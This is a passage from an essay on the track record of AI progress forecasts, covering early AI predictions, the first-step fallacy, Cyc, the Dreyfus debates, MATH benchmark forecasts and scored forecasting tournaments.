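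Staff and computing power have grown severalfold, so crossing the human range in months may still use more resources than a crossing that took decades. Models have not crossed the range on every kind of task, since they do poorly on METR's tasks that call for judgement.

### What evolution's timetable suggests

Evolution provides another record of how long each stage of intelligence took. Good observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form. He inferred that the main difficulty for AI lay in matching the potential of a small lizard, which cannot play draughts at all. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

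Moravec and another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, later made similar arguments. The abilities to see, move and stay alive took most of evolutionary history to develop, and abstract reasoning appeared only at the very end. They concluded that perception and movement were the hard part, and that reasoning was comparatively simple once the rest was in place.

The record of AI only partly supports this argument. Draughts programs could beat novices by about 1956, over half a century before vision programs matched untrained people. Progress in robotic grasping has been slower still. AI Impacts cites an old estimate by the roboticist Aaron Dollar that twenty years of work had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. But programs overtook the trained annotator on ImageNet in 2015, ten years before any reached gold-medal level in mathematics. Chess programs also took 49 years to get from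 beginner to champion, longer than they should have needed if abstract reasoning were as simple as the argument implies.

The argument also assumes that evolution took a long time because the early stages were difficult. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano disputes a similar inference from the fast rise of humans after they split from chimpanzees. He argues that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the ability to build up culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for those changes. Once selection began to favour such abilities, they improved quickly.

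If Christiano is right, evolution was slow to produce abstract reasoning because it barely selected for it, so its timetable is little guide to how hard AI is to improve. AI developers, by contrast, constantly select for useful abilities. Christiano therefore expects them to build slightly worse versions of a very capable AI before they build that AI, with no sudden jump from useless to brilliant.

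In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo was only partly convinced by this reply. Chimpanzees may lack advanced culture because a little of it is not much use. If each animal copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through an average chain of 10 animals before one gets it wrong. At 95%, the chain is twice as long. Small improvements in memory or social skills could therefore suddenly make culture worthwhile, and AI might make similar jumps even if developers consistently select for useful abilities.

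That argument resembles the one about errors compounding in long tasks, and it has the same weakness. One reader replied to Ngo that some skills are easier to copy than others; catching a fish, for example, is easier to copy than building a house. An animal that gradually gets better at copying might pass on a few easy skills first and harder ones later, so its culture could grow gradually even if each skill spreads suddenly.

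Ngo gave roughly even odds that simple changes would have made animals much better at culture, but only a 30% chance that AI developers would continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. They may spend years working on the wrong ideas while computers get faster, then find a neglected idea and make very rapid progress. To avoid this, they would have to keep trying ideas that do not yet work well, which is hard to justify when an older method gives better results on their current machines.

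## Forecasts that took early success for a first step

People can dismiss a good idea because computers are too small to make it work. They can also make the opposite mistake and assume a method that works on simple problems will soon work on hard ones, when it never will. The early gains are real but, consistent with the prediction claim, they are a poor guide to later progress.

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who was among the first researchers in machine translation, called this mistake the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted the term and, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), turned it against AI research in general. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

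1. A limited success is progress towards a goal only if the same method, developed further, can reach the goal.
2. A limited success does not show that the method can reach the goal.
3. So a limited success does not, by itself, show that anyone has made progress towards the goal.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus had already compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree to get to the moon. In 2012 he wrote instead that climbing a hill gives no assurance of reaching the sky by continuing, because the climber may have overlooked a serious problem ahead. He concluded that there was no reason to think AI research was making progress, or even that AI was possible.

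Early success can be evidence that a method will be able to reach the goal, though it isn't proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often dead-end methods, which can't reach the goal, also succeed early. Suppose a forecaster gives a new method a 10% chance of being able to reach the goal, and methods that can reach it succeed early 90% of the time. If dead-end methods succeed early 60% of the time, an early success raises the forecaster's estimate only to 14%. If they succeed early 10% of the time, it raises the estimate to 50%. Dead-end methods probably succeed early quite often, because researchers usually choose easy problems for their first demonstrations.

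The first premise is also too strict, since a dead-end method can leave behind tools or data that a better method needs. Alchemists never made gold, but chemists inherited their distilling equipment.

### Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program used a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that machines might be translating important kinds of text within three to five years.

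According to Asia Times, Dostert's team had picked sentences that suited the program, which made it look more powerful than it was. In a passage that Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel wrote of those years that researchers solved many problems in the first year, and many of them felt they would soon have a working system. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard. A forecaster who measured progress by the share of problems solved would have thought the work was nearly finished.

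The hard problems mostly concerned meaning. Bar-Hillel's best-known example is the sentence "The box was in the pen". A translator has to know that a box does not fit inside a writing pen to see that "pen" here means a child's playpen. A vocabulary of 250 chosen words creates few such choices, but they multiply quickly as the vocabulary grows. If ten words in a sentence have two possible translations each, the sentence has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible versions.

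In *Report on the State of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1959) told the US Navy's research office that fully automatic, high-quality translation was an unreasonable goal and that researchers should aim lower. According to Macklovitch (1995), his reason was that people know a lot about the world and can also infer new facts whenever they need them, and he could not conceive of a machine making such inferences as spontaneously as a human translator does.

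Funding for machine translation continued for several more years, and by the mid-1960s five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research. In 1966 ALPAC, a government advisory committee, reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to an AI textbook cited in Muehlhauser's (2016) study of past AI forecasts, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

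Machine translation is a good example of the first-step fallacy. Dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules gave quick results on simple sentences, but adding more of them did not give the systems knowledge of the world. Bar-Hillel had identified this obstacle in advance, which is much more useful to a forecaster than a general warning that one might exist.

Bar-Hillel was wrong, however, if he meant that no machine could ever choose the right meaning of "pen" in his sentence. Macklovitch still wrote in 1995 that the argument, on a narrow reading, was a logically impeccable demonstration that fully automatic high-quality translation was unattainable. Today's language models usually choose the right meaning. They learned to do so from enormous amounts of text, a different method from the one Bar-Hillel was criticising.

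### Simon's ten-year forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in a talk in November 1957 that some machines could already think, learn and create. He forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (unless the rules barred it from competing), discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. He also forecast that within the same period most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

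Simon could point to some early successes. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a beginner at a simplified form of chess on a six-by-six board. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein of IBM played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. The Logic Theorist, which Simon wrote with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic. In 1958 the three wrote that getting from existing programs to the ones Simon had forecast would take only moderate extrapolation.

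Dreyfus checked the forecasts in 1965, two years before they were due. Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves, and Dreyfus judged that no program could play even amateur chess. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program had found a proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. A leading researcher praised the proof as one that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus traced it to Pappus, who lived around AD 300. Gelernter had also suggested in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they did not. Newell and Simon vigorously criticised Dreyfus's report, and RAND released it over their objections, according to Brey (2001).

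All four forecasts failed by their deadline, but Simon's mistake about two of them was largely one of timing. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years late. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, although people, not the program, had come up with the conjecture.

Simon was also partly wrong about the method in chess. His group used rules of thumb, like those of human players, to avoid searching through too many moves, whereas Deep Blue relied much more on sheer search. Dreyfus had already noticed that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without rules of thumb, those without them did at least as well.

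The chess programs of the 1950s were therefore a first step towards a machine that could beat the world champion, but not necessarily towards general intelligence. According to a history of the field that Muehlhauser quotes, young researchers at the time believed that chess contained the core of human intellectual behaviour, and that anyone who understood it could apply the same principles elsewhere. Deep Blue's search turned out to be of little use for understanding sentences or recognising faces. The same success can be progress towards one goal and not another, so anyone who accuses a forecaster of the first-step fallacy has to specify the goal.

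### Cyc and the knowledge threshold

Douglas Lenat wrote two of the best-known learning programs of the 1970s and early 1980s. In *When Will Machines Learn?* (1989), he tried to explain why such programs always stopped improving. He argued that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows. A person who knows a lot can connect a new fact to something similar, but a program with little knowledge has nothing to connect it to. He estimated that even the largest learning programs contained about ten thousand pieces of knowledge, compared with a billion for a six-year-old.

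This is a version of the effort claim. If knowing more makes learning easier, recalcitrance falls as a system learns, and a weak system is hard to improve precisely because it is weak. There might then be a threshold of knowledge above which a system could continue on its own. (Reinforcement learning has a comparable threshold, since a model needs an occasional success to learn from.)

Lenat tried to get a system over the threshold by hand. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write down the common sense that encyclopaedia writers assume readers have, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to enter a one-volume encyclopaedia of about 30,000 articles, together with the common sense needed to understand it. They expected this to take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day. Each new article required dozens of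 new common-sense entries at first, but they guessed that after the first few thousand articles, they would need only about one new entry for every ten articles.

By 1989, Cyc had about half a million entries, and Lenat reported that each new fact took less and less work to add because the basic concepts it needed were already there. He expected ten times as many entries by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. At roughly that point, he expected it to become more efficient to let Cyc learn mostly by itself and from online texts. He joked that machines would learn on 1 September 1994.

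He expected the project to grow much faster than it ever had. The first half million entries had taken between four and five years, and he expected the next 4.5 million to take less than two, which would have meant adding entries about twenty times as fast.

After a person-century of work, Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the system had about a million hand-written statements, plus millions more that it had inferred from them. He argued that this number meant little, though it looks far short of 50 million, because one general rule can replace a million particular ones. For example, the rule that people seldom have two unrelated professions covers the fact that surgeons are rarely masons. The more important failure was that Cyc still did not learn mainly by reading. Lenat had very high hopes for the next ten years and wrote that the project was "now moving toward the transition point".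 Cyc never reached that point, and his company went on writing rules by hand for decades.

Cyc shows why claims about thresholds are hard to test. The 1985 plan was unusually candid in listing, for each milestone, what failure would look like and what the team would do about it. But if connecting Cyc to other programs did not improve them, one possible explanation was that the project had not yet passed "the knee of the curve". Anyone who believes in a threshold can always explain a failure by saying that the threshold is further on. Lenat deserves credit for giving a date, because without one nobody could have said he was wrong.

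Writing each entry did become easier, and Lenat took this as progress towards a machine that could learn from text. Language models later learned from text starting from random parameters, without any hand-built store of common sense. Lenat may still have been right that knowledge makes further learning easier, but he was wrong about how much of it a system needs before it can begin to read.

### Were early forecasters as overconfident as their reputation?

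Critics have quoted forecasts like Simon's for decades. The New York Review of Books was still using his claims about thinking machines as an example of computer enthusiasts' boasting a quarter of a century after he made them. Readers might naturally infer that AI researchers have always expected too much, and that forecasters should discount what researchers expect now.

Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see whether the field's reputation for hype was fair. He found that the hype was real, especially between 1956 and 1973. In 1967, for example, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. But other well-known quotations are less reliable or less extreme than they seem.

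The most extreme of these forecasts appeared in 1970 in *Life* magazine, which quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. The journalist also got basic facts wrong, calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and claiming that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could explore the moon by itself. Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take between four and four hundred years. That recollection is not conclusive either, because the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this range is from 1981.

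Simon's other famous forecast, from 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs that require adapting to rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or face-to-face service. He was still much too optimistic, but he was not clearly predicting a machine with human-level general intelligence.

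A survey from 1972 is better evidence than any single quotation. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field predicted when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of these, 27% expected it within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) By most standards, no system had reached that level by 2022, so the largest group was right. But the survey came late in the period of hype, and earlier failures may have made some respondents more cautious.

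The published forecasts are also a biased sample. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write about timing. He saw good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the 65 past forecasts he examined, only five of which came from the earliest AI scientists. The next wave of enthusiasm, in the early 1980s, was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks, so its collapse is weak evidence about forecasts of human-level AI.

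### Replies to Dreyfus

Dreyfus warned that early success might mislead, and he also tried to identify the limits of digital computers. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that digital computers could handle only two of them, simple association and simple formal problems such as draughts. He thought they could handle chess and other complex formal problems only to a small extent, and that progress on everyday activities such as understanding language would require a completely different kind of computer.

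Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). His most serious objection was that Dreyfus saw one algorithm fail and concluded that no algorithm could succeed. He also complained that Dreyfus never considered the size of the computer. Even if certain tasks had been too much for the machines of the 1950s, a computer with a million times the capacity might manage them.

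The difference between chess and draughts illustrates the second objection. Papert took 30 as a plausible average for the number of legal moves in a chess position, and 7 for draughts. Looking n moves ahead means examining 30ⁿ sequences in chess and 7ⁿ in draughts. For six moves, that is 729 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in draughts. A computer would need to be roughly 6,200 times as fast to look that far ahead in chess as in draughts, which is a large difference, but one of degree. Computers gained far more speed than that between 1960 and 1990.

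While one of Dreyfus's papers was in press, Papert arranged for him to play chess against a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. He replied that his remark about amateur chess had been a statement of fact about 1965, not a prediction. Papert thought this left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus's way of finding limits had failed its first test. If it was not, the limit he called near was above the level of most human players, and researchers were not deluded to expect machines of ordinary human ability.

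Papert was right about the logic, but his confidence that the field was not stagnating looks less justified in hindsight. By the mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see that methods that worked on simplified problems did not extend to realistic ones. Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's critics, but after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report he concluded that its criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

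He reads Dreyfus's claims about "digital computers" as claims about computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. This reading is generous, because Dreyfus wrote that significant developments in the two harder areas "must await computers of an entirely different sort". Neural networks on ordinary digital computers now recognise distorted patterns and translate natural languages, two of Dreyfus's examples of what such machines could not do.

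In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a machine whose individual components had no simple, describable job and did something recognisable only in groups. This is a fair description of a neural network. Shannon thought it might take a new type of computer, though a new type of program turned out to be enough. In 1963 he called the simulation of nerve cells an important line of research with a long-range future, and expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two.

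These cases give little support to the idea that experts can tell early on which methods have a ceiling. Lenat was as wrong about rival methods as about his own. He thought machine learning and language understanding would probably never scale up without something like Cyc. Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus judged existing methods well, but wrongly extended that judgement to methods nobody had invented yet. A forecast about a goal depends on judging both existing and future methods, because researchers who hit a ceiling can switch methods.

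### Do language models have a ceiling?

Critics now make the same argument about language models. In 2012 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, applied Dreyfus's image to the neural networks of the time, writing that a better ladder does not necessarily get you to the moon. He argues that such networks do well on problems close to their training examples but fail unpredictably on unfamiliar ones, and he wants to combine them with systems that reason by explicit rules. In 2023 he and Lenat proposed that ideas from Cyc could improve language models.

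Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that errors accumulate over a long answer, as they do in a task with many steps. He also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, so a system has to learn to predict what happens in the world, not only what people write about it.

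The argument that errors accumulate is the weaker of the two, because models trained to reason at length often notice and correct their mistakes. The argument about the physical world has more support. The best models still read analog clocks far less reliably than people do, and a lack of text about clocks can hardly be the reason.

ARC-AGI-3 is the strongest evidence from 2026 against a low ceiling. Its environments come without instructions, so they are closer than most tests to the unfamiliar problems on which Marcus expects neural networks to fail. The best like-for-like score still rose from near zero to over 60% within six months. This would be weaker evidence if developers had trained their models on many similar environments.

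The contrary evidence comes mainly from work that requires judgement. Human experts rejected the agents' research papers, and METR's researchers did not find the models' evaluation designs useful. Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's records as showing that its systems have progressed slowly on real research tasks.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a language model. If the term means a network trained only to predict text, LeCun and Marcus may well be right that language models have a ceiling. But that would be of little use to a forecaster, because the leading systems of 2026 also learn by reinforcement, run programs and check their own work. Marcus could fairly say that some of these additions are the kind he asked for. If the term covers everything that developers build around such a network, language models have already passed most of the tests that critics once expected them to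 fail, so the ceiling must be higher than those critics thought.

Forecasters can now learn more from tracking research judgement. If scores on it stay flat for several years while developers spend much more on improving them, a ceiling will become the more likely explanation. One year of rejected papers and useless designs is too little evidence, because all-or-nothing marking can hide improvement in weak systems.

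## Forecasts that took early failure for a lasting limit

Failures have misled forecasters before, because a small change to a method can turn failure into success. They could also mislead people who take the tasks that every current language model fails as evidence that such models can't get much better.

Neural networks are the standard example. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. The simplest one multiplies its inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and answers yes if the sum is above a threshold θ. It cannot detect when exactly one of two switches is on. Answering yes for either switch alone requires w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, so w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Answering no when both are off requires θ ≥ 0, so 2θ ≥ θ and therefore w₁ + w₂ > θ. But answering no when both are on requires w₁ + w₂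 ≤ θ, so no weights work.

The theorems about single-layer networks remain true, but a network with one more layer solves the problem easily. Minsky and Papert knew this and still guessed that studying deeper networks would lead nowhere. Many readers took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Historians disagree about how much harm it did, since interest was already fading. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a method that developers still use to train networks with several layers.

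Go is a different kind of case, because Go programs were not failing. In 2014 Rémi Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a professional who had given it a four-stone head start. Coulom guessed that winning without a head start might take another ten years, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol two years later. His guess was reasonable for the methods of the time, but DeepMind changed the method. (DeepMind's own paper called beating a professional a feat that people had thought at least a decade away, which also made its achievement look better.)

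### How the best MATH score rose from 6.9% to 50.3%

The MATH benchmark is a better-documented case because forecasters recorded numerical predictions in advance. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American school competitions. A program marks only the final answer. Six university students tried 20 of the problems in an hour. One who disliked mathematics got 40% right, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

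Language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best was a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and extra training on mathematics exercises. A version with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, so making the model 15 times larger had added only 1.5 points. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that, if scores kept rising by the same number of points with every tenfold increase in size, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%. The two GPT-2 scores are enough to reproduce that figure:

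(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.28 points per tenfold increase

(40 − 6.9) / 1.28 ≈ 26 tenfold increases

1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵ parameters

They concluded that larger models alone would not solve MATH and that the field would probably need new algorithms.

A straight line fits poorly near zero, where scores often follow an S-shaped curve. If the logarithm of the odds of success rises steadily instead, the same two scores give about 10¹⁹ parameters. This is 16 orders of magnitude below the straight-line estimate but still far more than anyone could build, so a better curve would not have changed the conclusion.

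In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create MATH, paid for forecasts of the best score on it in June of each of the next four years. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much, and wrote that a system that solved over half the problems would impress him.

On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google announced Minerva, a model that scored 50.3%. The forecasters had predicted 12.7%, and Minerva's score was far outside their 90% interval. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Minerva, listed 6.9% as the best previously published score. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

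Google built Minerva by training its PaLM models further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, keeping the formulas that ordinary text cleaning often removes. It also had Minerva solve each problem many times and give the most common answer. This helps because wrong answers tend to differ. If a model gets the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will usually be the most common.

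| Parameters | PaLM (%) | Minerva, one attempt (%) | Minerva, majority vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 14.1 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 27.6 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 33.6 | 50.3 |

The warning about size was fairly accurate. The largest PaLM model had 360 times as many parameters as the best GPT-2. Extending the straight line from 2021 would have predicted a score of about 10%, and it scored 8.8%. Training on technical text then added about 25 points, and voting across attempts added another 17. Even the smallest Minerva, on one attempt, beat the largest PaLM. But size mattered more after the technical training, since the largest Minerva scored more than twice as high as the smallest.

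The forecasters had one paper to go on, with results for two families of models, and they had no record of how scores changed over time. They could hardly have predicted Google's recipe, because the papers on step-by-step prompting and majority voting came out only in 2022. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues had found that models were less accurate when they wrote out the steps.

But forecasters had reasons to leave more room for a large rise. Few people had tried to improve the score. The models also had some ability that the average score barely reflected, since they solved up to 15% of the easiest problems and did better when given part of a solution. And scores on new tests had jumped before. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within about a year. Forecasters who took this into account might still have given a central estimate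 near 13%, but with a much wider interval.

Better training has since greatly improved small models' results. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored 84.9% on MATH-500, which contains 500 of the problems. The GPT-2 model that scored 6.9% was the same size. The comparison favors the newer model a little, because the problems had been public for four years, but the gain is still very large.

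### A better forecast one year later

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. His research group spent an hour listing ways to improve on Minerva. The 62-billion-parameter version produced at least one correct solution in 256 attempts on at least 68% of problems, but voting picked the right answer on 43%. A better way of choosing could therefore add up to 25 points, and the group could easily imagine a gain of 8. They expected about 5 more from training on more text and about 4 from a better-trained base model. Allowing for other improvements, Steinhardt put the likely gain at 21 points if a large organisation tried, which would raise the best score from 50% to 71%.

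He checked this against the trend in the best score, which by his count had risen by 2.9 points a month. At that pace it would reach 85% in a year. But progress on other tests had usually slowed after a big jump, so he assumed 60% of that pace and again got 71%. He also allowed a 12% chance of no significant progress, then raised his median to 73%, partly because the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was 74%. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%.

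The result on MATH was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) puts this at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at the 66th. Hypermind's forecasters did better on MATH, with a narrower range that contained the result, but their median of 72.5% for MMLU was far too low. Steinhardt had pointed out beforehand that just combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74% on MMLU.

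Most of the improvements on his list happened, though he forgot that newer models would also train on more general text. The main exception was a better way of choosing among answers. OpenAI had one that added about 10 points, but the question's rules excluded it because of its training data. Had it been allowed, the score would have been near 80%, and his median would have been too low.

Two forecasts are too few to show that he had become well calibrated. He was also forecasting from a score of 50%, where he could examine the remaining errors and estimate how many each fix would remove. A forecaster starting from a score of 6.9% had few successes to learn from.

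### Scorecards from a tournament, a survey and a panel

One advantage of larger studies is that organisers choose the questions before anyone knows which results will be surprising. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people made forecasts between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, writes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it could score 38 of the 172 questions by mid-2025.

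Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes all depended on progress in language models, so they were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. One mistake, expecting language models to improve more slowly than they did, explains all four low forecasts. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that forecasters made this mistake in 2022, but not evidence of four separate failures.

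The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore does not explain their errors about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

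Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. But the rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Applied to the MATH benchmark in 2021, neither rule would have predicted Minerva's score.

A later group, more enthusiastic about AI, did better. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, in which 421 people forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025. Most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's social media posts and newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts were close on two of five tests, somewhat off on two others and 20 points too low on Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking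 competitions.

The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%, but it combined early forecasts that were too low with later ones that were too high. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and people who answered early gave a median roughly 30 points too low. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, already above the early respondents' median for a year later. o3 later scored about 19% in Epoch's own tests. People who answered after OpenAI's announcement gave a median about 10 points too high. The early respondents treated a low score as a sign of slow progress, and the later ones seem to have made too much of one jump.

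The respondents' uncertainty about the tests was about right. Their 80% intervals contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the test, but only 58% of the time for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion a year, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date. But even if respondents had started from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion and assumed, as many did, that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year, they would have predicted at most $19 billion.

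The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round in which the panel forecast how the growing use of AI would affect AI research itself. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round held in April and May 2026, in which both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact on the United States over the next 20 years than they had expected nine months earlier. Nobody can score those forecasts yet. One upward revision doesn't show bad judgement, but if revisions keep going the same way, the panel has been reacting too slowly.

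### When progress was slower than forecasters expected

One of the four forecasts Steinhardt commissioned in 2021 was too optimistic. It was about how well programs could sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories after an attacker had slightly changed the pixels to fool them. Forecasters expected the best program to get 70.4% right by June 2022, but it got 66.6%, hardly better than a year earlier. Larger language models did not directly help with this problem, and far fewer people were working on it than on language. On the fourth test, recognising actions in videos, the forecast was 73.0% and the result was 75.3%.

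A larger set of questions shows no general tendency to underestimate or overestimate AI. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions out of 111 that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When a forecast was too optimistic, the outcome often fell below the forecast's 10th percentile.

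Some of those questions had little to do with AI capability. The computing questions included the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of new papers rises and falls with conference deadlines. Leaving these questions out would make the tournament look more like the other evidence, because forecasters underestimated progress on the test questions alone. It would also remove most of the cases in which forecasters were too enthusiastic about AI.

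The best-known recent overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's self-assessment from early 2026, estimates that progress on measurable quantities was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a milestone placed 24 months ahead would take about 37 months.

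A detailed scenario is not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team gave up some plausibility for specific detail. But he also says the overall timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so it is fair to count the slower pace as an error.

The AI Futures Project acknowledged one error about the recent past. It had set the research uplift for early 2025 too high, because METR had not yet published its trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. But in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a writer who seems to be one of the graders noted that AI companies were earning more than the scenario had predicted.

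Many bolder individual forecasts failed completely. *2025 in AI predictions* lists two for 2025 that did not come true. One gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. The other was an offer to bet up to $100,000 that general AI would arrive by the end of the year.

### Does a low starting score predict the direction of the error?

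The table below combines these cases. The FrontierMath medians before and after o3 are approximate. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which a human expert baseline scores 1. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software faults.

| Case | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go without a head start (2014) | Won with four stones | 10 years | 2 years | Too slow |
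| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 53.9% | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, June 2022 | about 66% | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| MATH, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 50.3% | 73% | 69.6% | Slightly too high |
| MMLU, June 2023 (Steinhardt) | 67.5% | 82% | 86.4% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025, before o3 | 2% | about 10% | 40.7% | Too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025, after o3 | 24% | about 50% | 40.7% | Too high |
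| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
| Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
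| *AI 2027*, measurable quantities | Not applicable | Scenario's pace | 65% of that pace | Too high |

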